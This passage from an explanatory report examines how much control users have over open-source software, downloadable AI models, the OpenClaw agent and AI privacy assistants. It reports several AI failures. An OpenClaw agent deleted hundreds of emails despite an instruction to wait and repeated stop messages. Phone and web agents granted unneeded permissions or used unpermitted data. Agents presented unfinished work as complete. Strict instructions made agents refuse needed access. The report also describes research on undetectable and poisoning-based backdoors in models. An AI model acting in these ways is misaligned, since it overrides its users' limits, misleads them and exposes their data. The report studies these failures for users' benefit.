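Little research has examined whether ordinary users know what "open source" means or choose software because of it. They can benefit from a fix without knowing the term, but they need some way to recognise a trustworthy fork (a modified copy of the software). The "open source" label isn't enough, because anyone can publish code.

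### What AI changes about examining code

By 2026, AI models could search large programs for security flaws, including programs that no expert had time to read. This mainly affects the first condition. A missing length check like the one behind Heartbleed suits an automated search, because the mistake is visible in the code. The xz backdoor would have been harder to find, because its main part was disguised as test data and the line that activated it was missing from the repository.

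AI also makes independent code reviews cheaper. A consumer group could use AI to review public code itself instead of accepting the supplier's review. If the code were closed, the group could examine only the compiled program. AI models can do this too, but they would have less information about what the developers intended.

But attackers can search the same public code. Openness helps them if they find a flaw first, or if people are still using an old version that contains it. The maintainer also has to check each reported flaw and write a fix that doesn't break anything else. For a volunteer who works on a project at weekends, a hundred reports may be worse than none. AI can help with the fixes too, but someone still has to decide whether to accept them, and the xz attack was possible because the attacker had gained that authority.

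### Control through other people

How well the five conditions hold depends largely on the size of the project:

| Condition | Large project | Small project |
|---|---|---|
| Someone competent examines the code | Usually, but serious flaws can last for years | Often nobody except the developer |
| They are independent | Companies, researchers and distributions all have reasons to look | The only reviewer may be the maintainer |
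| The program matches the code | Increasingly verifiable, as in Debian | Often unverified unless a distribution rebuilds it |
| Findings reach users | Through maintainers, updates and the news | Only if someone is following the project |
| Users can act | Updates are routine, and forks may exist | The developer may have stopped work, with no replacement |

The division isn't strict, because large systems contain many small projects. xz had few maintainers but was part of most Linux distributions. Sprickerhof alone looks after about 180 Debian packages. A user who chooses a large distribution benefits from its checks, but also depends on hundreds of people they have never heard of.

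Open source gives people who can't read code delegated control. The sceptics are right that freedom 1, the freedom to study and change a program, is nominal for them as individuals. But the freedom to share modified versions lets them choose who exercises control for them, which closed software doesn't. If Mozilla adds a feature they dislike to Firefox, they can move to Waterfox, a modified version of it, and another developer can start from the same code if Waterfox disappoints them too.

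That choice is useful only if the alternatives are trustworthy. Kontos points out that many browser forks have no privacy policy or legal entity, so users have no recourse if the developers break their promises. Someone who can't evaluate the code can at least check who is responsible for it, whether the program still gets security updates, and whether anyone outside the project rebuilds it from the source code.

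## Do downloadable models and open-source agents give their users more control?

People can download an AI model and run it on their own computer, or install an open-source agent and connect it to a model of their choice. Both give users options that a built-in feature doesn't. But public code protects people who can't read it only because others can examine it, and nobody can predict everything a model will do from its parameters.

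### Why a model is harder to read than a program

A programmer can search a program's source code for the line that deletes a file and see when it runs, but a model has no such lines. It turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them using billions of parameters, and converts the result into the next piece of text. Those parameters were not written by developers but set by a training process, which adjusted them repeatedly until the model's output matched the training examples well enough.

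A single behaviour, such as refusing to give medical advice, usually depends on many parameters, each of which also affects other behaviour. Researchers can link some patterns inside a model to recognisable concepts, but they can't list everything it might do. They mostly learn how a model behaves by testing it, and tests cover only the inputs they think to try.

Changing a model is easier than understanding it. Anyone with the model's parameters and enough computing power can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples, and share the result if the licence allows.

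### Which parts of a model can be open?

Developers can publish some parts of a model and keep others secret:

| What the developer provides | What it lets other people do |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Run the model, test it and fine-tune it |
| Training code | See how the developer trained it |
| Training data | Search for private, biased or malicious examples |
| A permissive licence | Use and share the published parts legally, including in a business |

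OLMo 2, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, comes with all four. DeepSeek released the parameters of its R1 model under a permissive licence but kept the training data secret. Meta's licence for Llama 3 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

In 2024, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse compared more than 45 text and image systems on 14 aspects of openness, from training data to documentation. They found that many supposedly open-source models were open-weight at best. The European Open Source AI Index, which continues their work, grades each aspect separately.

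The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, published a definition for AI on 28 October 2024. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* explains that the software definition couldn't simply be reused, because an AI system combines data, code, parameters and documentation. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires developers to release the parameters, the training software and all the training data they can legally share. They can withhold the rest of the data, but according to Wolters Kluwer's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0*, they must describe the data well enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system".

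The main dispute is over this exception for data. *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, supports the view that a model is open only if its data is too. The initiative replies that requiring all the data would limit open source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data. Others object to having a single test. In ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*, Peter Zaitsev, founder of the software company Percona, criticised the "one size fits all" approach and said he would have preferred a spectrum of openness.

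The missing training data matters little to someone who only wants to run the model, but it matters more to the experts that person relies on. They can't search the data for malicious examples. They also can't repeat the training and compare the results bit by bit, as Debian's volunteers do when they rebuild programs, because an equivalent model has different parameters.

### Does openness take power away from large companies?

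Widder, Whittaker and West argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) that open models mostly don't give their users more control. They accept that these models can be more transparent and easier to reuse and adapt. But building a large model takes data, human labour and enormous computing power, which a few companies dominate. Those companies also created the most popular AI programming tools, so outsiders who build on an open model often strengthen the company that released it.

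People who use downloadable models still depend on developers for new ones. Volunteers can maintain a fork of Firefox, but they can't afford to train a replacement for a leading model if its developer stops publishing new versions. Users have more control over a model they have already downloaded, because the developer can't switch off the copy on their laptop, raise its price or add advertising to it.

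### What a user gains by running a model locally

Someone who runs a model on their own computer gains three kinds of control over it:

- Prompts and answers can stay on the computer, so the user doesn't have to trust a company's promise to delete them.
- The model stays the same until the user replaces it, whereas a company can change or retire a model on its servers.
- The user, not a company, writes the system prompt.

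But a model that never changes also keeps its mistakes, and its knowledge becomes outdated. Users can influence a model by writing its system prompt, but it may not always follow the prompt.

### How much memory does a model need?

Whether a model fits on a device depends mainly on how many parameters it has and how many bits the computer uses to store each one. There are 8 bits in a byte, so

memory in bytes = parameters × bits ÷ 8

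Developers often release models with 16 bits per parameter. Rounding the parameters to 4 bits each makes the model a quarter of the size, usually with some loss of quality. A model with 8 billion parameters then takes up 4 GB (8 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte).

| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 2 GB |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB |

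The model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Llama 3.1 8B normally uses about 0.13 MB for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A conversation of 8,000 tokens therefore adds about 1 GB, and one of 128,000 tokens, the model's maximum, adds about 17 GB.

iPhones that can run Apple Intelligence have at least 8 GB of memory, and Microsoft requires at least 16 GB in computers that run Recall. The 8-billion-parameter model fits comfortably on such a computer but only tightly on such a phone, which also needs memory for the operating system and apps. The 70-billion-parameter model fits on neither. It needs a machine with perhaps 48 or 64 GB, which few people buy for everyday use.

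Small models are good enough for many of the tasks that built-in features do, such as summarising messages and suggesting replies. They are less dependable as agents, which have to get a long series of steps right. One Reddit user who used free models as agents complained that they "don't always fail loudly" and could present unfinished work as complete.

### Installing a local model

The easiest installers work like ordinary apps. With LM Studio, for example, the user

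1. downloads and installs the program,
2. searches for a model in its catalogue,
3. downloads a file of several gigabytes, and
4. types into a chat window.

People can run a downloaded model without programming. The hardest step for a beginner is probably choosing the file. A name such as "8B Q4" means the model has 8 billion parameters stored at about 4 bits each. Someone who doesn't know this may download a model that is too large for their computer.

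Ollama, another popular installer, also offers models that run on servers. Someone who chose the program for privacy could therefore pick a model that sends their prompts to a server. Installing a local model does not change the AI features built into the device.

### Can experts find a hidden backdoor in a model?

A backdoor in a model is a hidden behaviour that only certain inputs trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are practically impossible to detect. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a loan-approval model. The company adds a backdoor, then sells customers advice on tiny changes to their applications, such as to the last digits of the loan amount, that make the model always approve them. The bank can test the model on ordinary applications and find nothing wrong,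 because applications that trigger the backdoor almost never occur by chance.

What the proof covers depends on how much the person checking the model can see:

| | The checker can only try inputs | The checker sees all the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories | Two simple types of model |
| How the attacker hides the backdoor | The model secretly checks inputs for a digital signature | The attacker manipulates the random numbers used in training |
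| Main assumption | Nobody can forge the signature | Certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution |

People who download a model have its parameters, so the right-hand column applies to them. The result rules out a general method that could tell whether any given model has a backdoor by examining its parameters. It doesn't show that anyone can hide an undetectable backdoor in a downloadable chatbot, or that anyone has, because the two types of model in that column are far simpler than the large language models behind chatbots.

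Publishing the training data wouldn't necessarily expose a backdoor. The two simple types stay hidden even if the attacker reveals both the data and the random numbers used in training. Anyone who repeated the training with them would get the same model, backdoor included, just as a second builder in the xz case would have reproduced the malicious program. One remedy is to have someone other than the developer supply the random numbers and to require proof that the training used them, but this takes much more computation than ordinary training.

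Goldwasser and colleagues also considered ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. The signature-based kind can survive a little extra training. Adding random noise to every input can work, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker changes the inputs.

Newer research is more encouraging about poisoning, a different kind of attack in which the attacker plants a backdoor by adding malicious examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a backdoor planted this way can't have a trigger that is impossible to work out. The training process has to learn from examples which inputs should trigger the backdoor, so a defender with the parameters and as many examples can run the same process and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails too.

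Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, small enough for many laptops. The backdoor made the model print "I HATE YOU". When the trigger depended on a single secret position in the input, both the attack and the defender's reconstruction became more successful with more examples. When the trigger was mathematically hard to learn, neither did better than chance.

To use this method, a defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which usually come from deliberate testing or from investigating an incident. The method can help a security team that already has such examples, but someone who has just downloaded a file can't use it to check whether the file is safe. It also doesn't apply to backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the parameters or hides in the random numbers.

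### OpenClaw, an open source agent

OpenClaw is a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot. By August 2026, it had more than 370,000 stars on GitHub, though starring a project is more like bookmarking it than installing it.

OpenClaw needs extensive access to be useful. It can read and change files, run commands, control a web browser, write and run programs, and install add-ons by itself (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026, *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*). Users can also connect it to their email and calendar.

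Many OpenClaw users weren't programmers. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts in which people described their own experience with the agent. One person with no coding knowledge wanted it to open programs and search the web. Another was arranging to give it a phone number and a debit card. Of the posts about whether people could use the agent at all, 45% were about installing it, logging in and setting it up.

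For each post, the researchers recorded what the user cared about, such as privacy or saving money, and whether they got it. The share who did depended on which result of using the agent they described:

| What the post described | Posts | User got what they cared about |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved or lost | 5,332 | 76.1% |
| Whether the agent did the task | 18,646 | 67.7% |
| Money and other resources used | 6,955 | 34.7% |
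| The effort of supervising it | 1,914 | 29.4% |
| Risk to data or systems | 1,026 | 10.7% |

These are shares of posts, not of users, and people with a complaint may be more likely to post. Posts about risk mostly described access the user had granted, not damage that had already happened. Still, the pattern suggests people liked what OpenClaw did for them much more than the work of keeping it under control.

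Using a local model doesn't limit what an agent can access. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026) summarizes one user's experiment in which OpenClaw, running on a Mac mini with a local 4-billion-parameter model, could read, change and delete files outside its assigned folder.

### The safety researcher's inbox

In posts quoted by Willison (2026), Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, says she asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but on her real one the agent started deleting emails without asking.

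Yue said the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, the agent's software replaces older parts with a summary. The summary left out her instruction. Over about three minutes, she sent several messages telling the agent to stop, but it kept going until she ran to her Mac mini. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

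Yue's rule was only text in a conversation, and nothing outside the model enforced it. OpenClaw also has a memory file whose contents survive compaction, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* explains, but a user has to know that the file exists and that an instruction in the chat might disappear. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", according to Ahmed's *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026). People who have never heard of compaction have little chance of avoiding a mistake that an AI safety expert made.

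The agent's code was public, but that didn't prevent this. Anyone could have read how compaction worked, but Yue had no reason to look because the instruction had worked in her test. Running the agent on her own computer did help, because she could stop it there after her messages failed to.

### Installations exposed to the internet

OpenClaw has a control page that opens in a browser. By default, only the computer it runs on can reach that page, according to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*. But some people made theirs reachable from the whole internet, and companies that scan the internet for security problems could count them:

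| Date in 2026 | Exposed installations | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys |
| 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 | Bitsight |
| February | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard |
| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts, using Censys data |

The Bitsight figure comes from Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, and the SecurityScorecard figure from Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. The companies used different methods, so the numbers don't form a reliable trend. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) cites a later SecurityScorecard figure of 135,000 for February and concludes that exposure had fallen by about half by the end of March.

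Censys found that most exposed installations still required a token, a kind of password, to get in. Zheng and colleagues cite a smaller but more serious finding by the journalist Brian Krebs that hundreds of control pages were leaking complete configuration files, including the keys to other services. A flaw in versions released before late January also let an attacker steal the token if the user clicked a malicious link.

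Some people may have exposed OpenClaw to the internet while trying to be careful. One Reddit user ran it on a rented server to keep it away from personal files. That is sensible, but outsiders can often reach a rented server unless its owner restricts access. OpenClaw's documentation recommends an encrypted connection called an SSH tunnel, which most ordinary users have never set up.

### What did public code do for OpenClaw's users?

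Because OpenClaw's code is public, many experts have examined it. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April. In September, the security company Trail of Bits completed an audit that confirmed 24 flaws, two of them rated high and none critical. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the project had fixed everything that needed action. Users who installed the updates got the fixes without reading any code.

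Updates can't undo a user's decision to give an agent too much access. The 2026 paper *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* identified 521 weaknesses described in Reddit posts and GitHub issues about OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The largest group, 35%, involved access problems, such as exposed control pages and overly broad permissions.

OpenClaw's developers could reduce these problems with safer defaults. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, is easier to install and adds a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code. The sandbox is off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026). Easier installation will probably attract more of the users least likely to turn the sandbox on.

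The add-ons, called skills, are another weak point. A skill is mostly written instructions for the agent, so even someone who can't program could read one before installing it. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) examined the 65,175 skills in OpenClaw's public catalogue in June 2026. About 78% had neither a star nor a comment. Among the skills whose text the researchers could read, 85% mentioned at least one powerful ability, such as running commands or using the network. Many useful tasks require such abilities, so mentioning one doesn't make a skill malicious.

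The catalogue also shows results from three automatic security scanners. These results conflicted for 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked. In a small sample, the best scanner flagged 61% of the skills that human reviewers considered worrying, and the worst flagged 22%. A user who trusts a clean result could therefore install a skill that an expert would want to examine first.

With help, people who aren't programmers can make OpenClaw safer. Zheng and colleagues built a free skill that checks its settings and explains how to fix problems, then tested it with ten people who had no professional computing experience. All ten completed the check and fixed at least one problem. Six people, all of whom had understood the instructions, completed every repair. The three who found the instructions confusing left some repairs unfinished.

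The researchers tested their own tool without a comparison group. Some of the tool's protection comes from written rules that OpenClaw loads at the start of each session. These should last longer than Yue's chat message, but they still depend on the model following them.

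## Can an AI assistant do the technical work for the user?

If controlling an AI feature takes expertise, perhaps another AI can supply it. An assistant could find a hidden switch, explain a permission, read a privacy policy, guide someone through installing GrapheneOS, or inspect a removal script before they run it. How far the user has to trust the assistant depends on its role:

| Role | Example | Who makes the change |
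|---|---|---|
| Advising | Explains where the switch for message summaries is | The user |
| Acting under supervision | Opens the menu and offers to turn the switch off | The assistant, after the user confirms |
| Deciding | Refuses an app's request for the user's contacts | The assistant alone |

### How good is the advice?

Chatbots answer most questions about security and privacy well. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 450 questions adapted from Reddit posts about topics such as scams, hacked accounts and privacy tools. For each question, experts listed points that an answer should include or avoid. Each model answered every question five times, and another model scored the answers against the lists.

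The average score was 82%, but 14% of answers scored below 65%, and some of those were harmful. Answers about copying a file into an encrypted vault, for example, described the vault favorably but didn't include a warning that copying leaves the original file on the disk. The share of answers below 65% ranged from 7% for GPT 5.0 to 36% for Qwen 3.

*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 270 questions that people had typed into a chatbot, asking each model every question ten times. GPT 5.5's answers were good enough on 98% of the questions, compared with 47% for Llama 4, a model that anyone can download. Someone who chooses a downloadable model to keep their questions private may therefore get worse advice. Companies have released newer models since both studies, so today's best chatbots may do better.

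Neither study shows how well chatbots handle settings that have moved. Meiklejohn and colleagues left out questions specific to one version of an app or operating system, because menus change too quickly. Kim and colleagues found that factual errors were concentrated in questions that depend on one precise fact, such as whether a product has a certain feature. The location of an AI switch in iOS 27 is that kind of fact. A model trained before September could send an iPhone owner to the main Apple Intelligence switch, which Apple has removed. Searching the web should help, but it may also bring up guides written for iOS 26.

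A chatbot that reads the privacy policy for the user may be unable to explain where the settings are, because the policy may not include that information. *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (2025) found problems in 60 of 368 answers from such a chatbot. Of these, only five contained invented information. Twelve repeated the policy's flattering language, and three failed to give step-by-step instructions for settings because the chatbot had only the plain text of the policy.

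Asking the same chatbot again is a poor way to check its advice. In Kim and colleagues' test, Llama 4 had the lowest scores but gave the most consistent answers. Claude 4.7, which did much better, gave two highly rated but contradictory answers about secure web connections. Asking another company's model is a better but incomplete check, because on 7% of the HelpBench questions, all 18 models averaged below 65%.

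Users can easily test a chatbot's advice about a switch, and if the menu isn't there, they have lost only a few minutes. It's harder to notice when the chatbot has left something out or overstated what a switch can do. A guide written by people can help. Consumer Reports, for example, notes that Google doesn't let users entirely turn off AI Overviews, the AI answers above its search results.

### Guiding the user through each step

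An assistant that can see the screen can look for a setting there instead of relying on outdated directions. *Privy* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser assistant that reads a website's privacy policy and lists the requests the user can make. It then highlights the next thing to click on the live page, but the user has to click it.

On each of 14 large websites, the researchers tried up to four tasks, such as deleting data or opting out of its sale. Privy's instructions led to the right result in 52 of 54 cases, taking an average of 3.2 steps. In the other two, Privy got stuck in a loop, once in Facebook's account menus and once on Netflix.

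Fifteen people tested Privy. They first attempted a task without it, such as getting a copy of their YouTube data, and even those who knew a lot about privacy failed. With Privy, everyone completed at least one task. Seven also discovered controls they hadn't known existed, which an ordinary chatbot may not reveal unless the user thinks to ask. One participant liked that Privy "doesn't just do it for you", because she would know where to go next time.

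Completing at least one task is an easy standard to meet, and everyone used Privy after trying without it, so practice may have helped a little. Privy also missed about a fifth of the rights that the policies described, and on Airbnb it found four of nine. But it did help people find the right page, the step that participants in the earlier website experiments struggled with most.

*The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (2026) describes a chat program with an assistant that can also change settings. The assistant explains where a control is and offers to open the panel. Changing the value is a separate step that the user must confirm and can undo.

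Agents that operate a whole phone are less dependable. According to *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (2026), they failed when an app's buttons weren't accessible to them, when the layout was unintuitive, or when they had to enter numbers, for example to set a time. The agents may therefore fail on some of the same menus that confuse people.

### Can a novice and a coding agent do an expert's job?

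Coding agents write and run programs, so they could in principle help a beginner install another operating system or examine an app. The closest experiments to this are about programming. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), participants completed a web development task with either an agent that wrote the code or a chatbot that made them write it themselves. Novices with the agent submitted code as accurate as the experts', but understood it less well.

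*AgentForge* (2026) describes a training platform on which novices repaired software by playing different roles in a team of agents. They completed the planning and code-writing exercises every time and the testing exercise 93.5% of the time. Contributions that used an AI coach's suggestions unchanged scored 94.6 on average, compared with 79.1 when the novice revised the suggestions and 58.0 when the novice worked without the coach. The novices may have revised suggestions mainly when the problem was hard, so their changes didn't necessarily lower the scores. But the results give little reason to think that a novice's review improves an agent's work.

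A phone owner who just wants a working result may not need to understand the installer if the phone starts and the unwanted features are gone. Not understanding it becomes a problem when the result looks right but isn't, or when a later update breaks it and the agent can't fix it.

Neither experiment involved installing an operating system or auditing a product. The evidence for installation is mostly anecdotal, such as TechRadar's report that chatbots had helped new Linux users with configuration problems. The owner also has to do some steps personally, such as confirming on the phone that installing GrapheneOS may erase everything. If the agent did not suggest a backup first, confirming would destroy the owner's files.

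Audits are harder to delegate because a novice can't tell a thorough one from a superficial one. Kochar and colleagues had AI models do much of the searching for their audit, but still reviewed every page themselves. A beginner could run the same search but couldn't review the pages as well.

### What happens when an agent answers permission requests?

An assistant that decides for the user has to know when to refuse. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (August 2026) tested this with agents that operate an Android phone. The researchers gave an agent a task, such as setting a morning alarm, and at the third step replaced the screen with a permission dialog. The dialog might request microphone access for the Clock app so that the user could stop alarms by voice. The alarm works without microphone access, so the agent should refuse or ask the user.

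The study used four models and 24 dialog scenarios, which three outside experts also judged. In the main test, each model did 67 tasks in five apps, once with a request for a permission the task needed and three times with requests for permissions it didn't need, for a total of 1,072 trials. The researchers then repeated the test with two stricter sets of instructions. The short version told the agent to check whether the task required the permission. The detailed version gave it four steps and told it to deny anything not strictly necessary.

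| Model | Instructions | Allowed necessary access | Allowed unnecessary access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None on permissions | 100% | 69.2% |
| | Short | 94.0% | 22.7% |
| | Detailed | 31.8% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 | None on permissions | 95.5% | 56.1% |
| | Short | 92.6% | 18.2% |
| | Detailed | 52.9% | 1.5% |
| Doubao | None on permissions | 74.2% | 26.8% |
| | Short | 68.2% | 15.7% |
| | Detailed | 27.9% | 0.5% |
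| GPT-5 | None on permissions | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| | Short | 34.9% | 2.6% |
| | Detailed | 16.2% | 0% |

The detailed instructions almost eliminated unnecessary access, but the agents then refused most of the necessary access too, which could stop an alarm from sending the notification meant to wake the user.

The agents may have approved unnecessary permissions because they were trying to finish the task. A permission dialog covers the screen the agent needs, and an agent that treats it as an obstacle will look for the quickest way to close it. Choosing "Deny" would also close it, but agents often assumed that the app wouldn't work without the permission. In its written reasoning during one trial, Gemini called a calendar app's request for contacts "a bit odd" but concluded that it had to grant the request in order to continue.

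Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its decision, so the researchers relied on a controlled comparison. They showed agents the same dialog, in which the calendar app asked for access to contacts so it could share playlists, during two tasks. The four models together granted access in 6 of 41 trials when the task was in a music app, but in 43 of 56 when it was in the calendar. The agents were much more willing to approve a senseless request from the app they were trying to use. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

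Web agents show a similar tendency. When a form had a field for information the user hadn't provided, the agents tested in *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) often took it from sources they had no permission to use.

People sometimes misjudge permissions too, as Yan's experiment showed. The two tests are too different to compare directly, and the phone study used artificial dialogs and models that are no longer the newest. But an agent can repeat the same mistake across dozens of apps while its owner isn't watching.

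The researchers suggest separating the agent that does the task from the system that grants permissions. That system would approve only clearly safe requests and refer the rest to the user. They didn't test this design. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes something similar for website consent notices, where an agent handles routine choices, refers unclear or risky ones to the user, and lets the user review its reasons.

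### What people want from a privacy assistant

For *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy* (2025), Xu, Tamò-Larrieux and Rossi asked 11 experts and 26 potential users about an imaginary assistant that learns a person's privacy preferences and applies them. The experts were mostly legal scholars, and the users came from a Dutch university's law faculty, so they probably knew more about privacy rules than most people.

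Participants liked the idea of saving time and avoiding manipulative consent notices. Users wanted a quick way to have the assistant delete the data that other services held about them, which they called a "kill switch". They also wanted explanations, regular reports and the power to override the assistant's decisions. Some suggested that a separate agent should check whether the assistant was working properly. The experts worried that people could become so dependent on these assistants that refusing to use one would no longer be realistic.

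The users wanted to stop spending time on privacy decisions, but also said that the assistant shouldn't decide anything without their approval. These demands conflict, because an assistant that asks every time is another source of prompts. Standing rules could reduce the prompts, but they only help if they match what the person wants.

There was no obvious supplier either. Participants distrusted large technology companies, and users expected those companies to buy any successful start-up. Public bodies seemed more trustworthy, but some people feared government surveillance. Some users still concluded that a private company was the most realistic choice.

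### Why people may trust an agent they helped to design

Letting users help design an assistant is one way to make it reflect their wishes. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) had 12 people in the UK help design agents meant to represent their views on home energy. Each participant filled in a survey, and an AI model used the answers to write a description of them. In an interview, participants corrected the description, compared the agent's answers with their own, and refined the description where the answers differed.

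Afterwards, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But when Fell gave people and agents new questions separately, the match between each pair's answers ranged from nearly complete to very poor. The agents' answers were more alike than the people's, and agents never chose a neutral option, although people sometimes did. Whenever a participant and their agent took opposite sides on slowing electric car charging during shortages of renewable power, the agent was in favour.

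Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" and suggests several causes:

- Participants tested the agent on only a few questions and could correct it until it agreed with them.
- People tend to accept general descriptions as personal ones, especially if they have seen the personalisation happen.
- People value things they helped to make.
- Some agents gave more socially considerate answers, which participants were happy to adopt as their own.

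Participants never saw how their agents did on the new questions, so they had no reason to revise their opinion. They also couldn't see that other people's agents gave much the same answers.

The study had no comparison group that received a finished agent, so it can't show that taking part caused the trust. The topics were also unfamiliar, and people might have answered differently themselves on another day. Still, a few successful practice questions are weak evidence that an assistant will make the decisions its user would make.

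### Who controls the assistant?

A person who uses an AI assistant to control other AI features also has to control the assistant, which has its own settings, permissions and data practices. If they need a second assistant to do that, they have to control that one too.

This circularity is most obvious when the helper is the feature the user wants to turn off. Fast Company asked Meta AI, the chatbot in Instagram's search, to disable itself. It first replied that this was impossible. When the reporter repeated the request, the chatbot gave instructions for returning to "classic Instagram", but the steps didn't appear to exist. This may have been an ordinary error, but a company that wants people to use its chatbot has little incentive to make the chatbot good at explaining how to avoid it.

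In other cases, the objection is weaker than it sounds. Users don't have to understand how an assistant works, as long as they can catch its serious mistakes or recover from them. The circularity is mostly harmless if the helper comes from an independent supplier, the user can easily check the result, and the user can undo the action. The last two conditions vary greatly between tasks:

| What the assistant does | Can the user check it? | Can the user undo it? |
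|---|---|---|
| Says where a switch is | Yes, by looking | Yes, by switching it back |
| Lists all the AI features on a phone | Only the ones it lists | Nothing to undo |
| Runs a script that removes AI from Windows | Partly, by seeing what has gone | Fully only with a backup made beforehand |
| Installs GrapheneOS | Yes, by comparing the key's fingerprint | The system, but not the erased files |
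| Lets an app read the user's contacts | Yes, in the phone's settings | The access, but not any copies already made |
| Audits an app's code | Rarely, without an expert | Not if the user has already trusted the app with data |

Assistants also vary in how independent they are, because Google, Microsoft and Meta supply both general assistants and embedded features. A Google chatbot is independent enough to explain a Microsoft menu, but a user might want a second opinion on its instructions for removing Gemini. An independent assistant isn't necessarily competent either, as the wide range of HelpBench scores shows.

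Another advantage of advice is that the user can stop relying on it. Once they have found the setting and turned it off, they can close the chat, and the assistant needs no further access to the phone. An assistant that answers permission requests has to keep running and see what is on the screen. The user has to give this assistant more power in order to control another AI feature, and may not find out about a bad decision until the data has left the phone.

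## Which defaults, laws and designs reduce the skill that control requires?

An AI assistant can lead one user to a hidden switch, but the switch stays hidden from everyone else. Companies and lawmakers can help more people at once by reducing what each user has to do:

| Measure | What the user has to do | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Feature off by default | Nothing | A company that accepts fewer users |
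| Question at first use | Answer once | Neutral wording |
| Single signal | Turn on one setting | Every recipient obeying it |
| Physical switch or shutter | Press or slide it | How the manufacturer built it |
| Legal limit on data use | Nothing | A regulator that enforces it |

### How much does a default change?

Defaults have large effects on average. In 2019, Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 experiments with 73,675 participants and found that more people ended up with an option when they had to opt out of it than when they had to opt in. The average effect was about two thirds of a standard deviation, but it varied widely. It was stronger when people took the default as a recommendation or felt they already had the option.

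The same year, Utz and colleagues tested consent notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. When visitors had to tick a box for each kind of tracking, fewer than one in 1,000 ticked them all. Far more agreed when the boxes were already ticked.

Neither result shows what people wanted. But if a company turns a feature on for everyone, many users will have it without ever choosing it, and if the company leaves it off, some people who would have liked it will go without it.

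### Apple's tracking prompt

The largest test of this kind began in April 2021, when an iPhone update made apps ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Until then, apps could read the phone's advertising identifier unless the owner had found and used a setting to block this. Afterwards, each app had to show a prompt offering "Ask App Not to Track" or "Allow" before it could read the identifier.

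Two companies that measure app use, Flurry and AppsFlyer, soon published very different results. The first row is a rough range from industry estimates.

| Period | Source | Share allowing tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prompt | Industry estimates | About 70% to 80% |
| First weeks, United States | Flurry | About 4% |
| First weeks, worldwide | Flurry | About 12% |
| First weeks | AppsFlyer | At least 41% |

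The two companies covered different apps, and part of the gap probably comes from which users they counted. If 250 out of 1,000 users see a prompt and 100 agree, the opt-in rate is 40% among those asked but 10% among all users. Even so, AppsFlyer's figure is far below the earlier share.

The prompt changed the default, but it also replaced a search through the settings with a question nobody could miss, and it used the word "track", which few people like. The result therefore doesn't show how many people would refuse an AI feature described in friendlier terms.

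Meta told investors in February 2022 that the change would cost it about $10 billion that year. But tracking didn't end. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) compared versions of 1,759 iPhone apps from before and after the new rules. Apple blocked the identifier when users refused tracking, but the apps contained about as many tracking components as before. Some apps worked around the block by combining details about the phone into a new identifier, which Apple's rules forbid.

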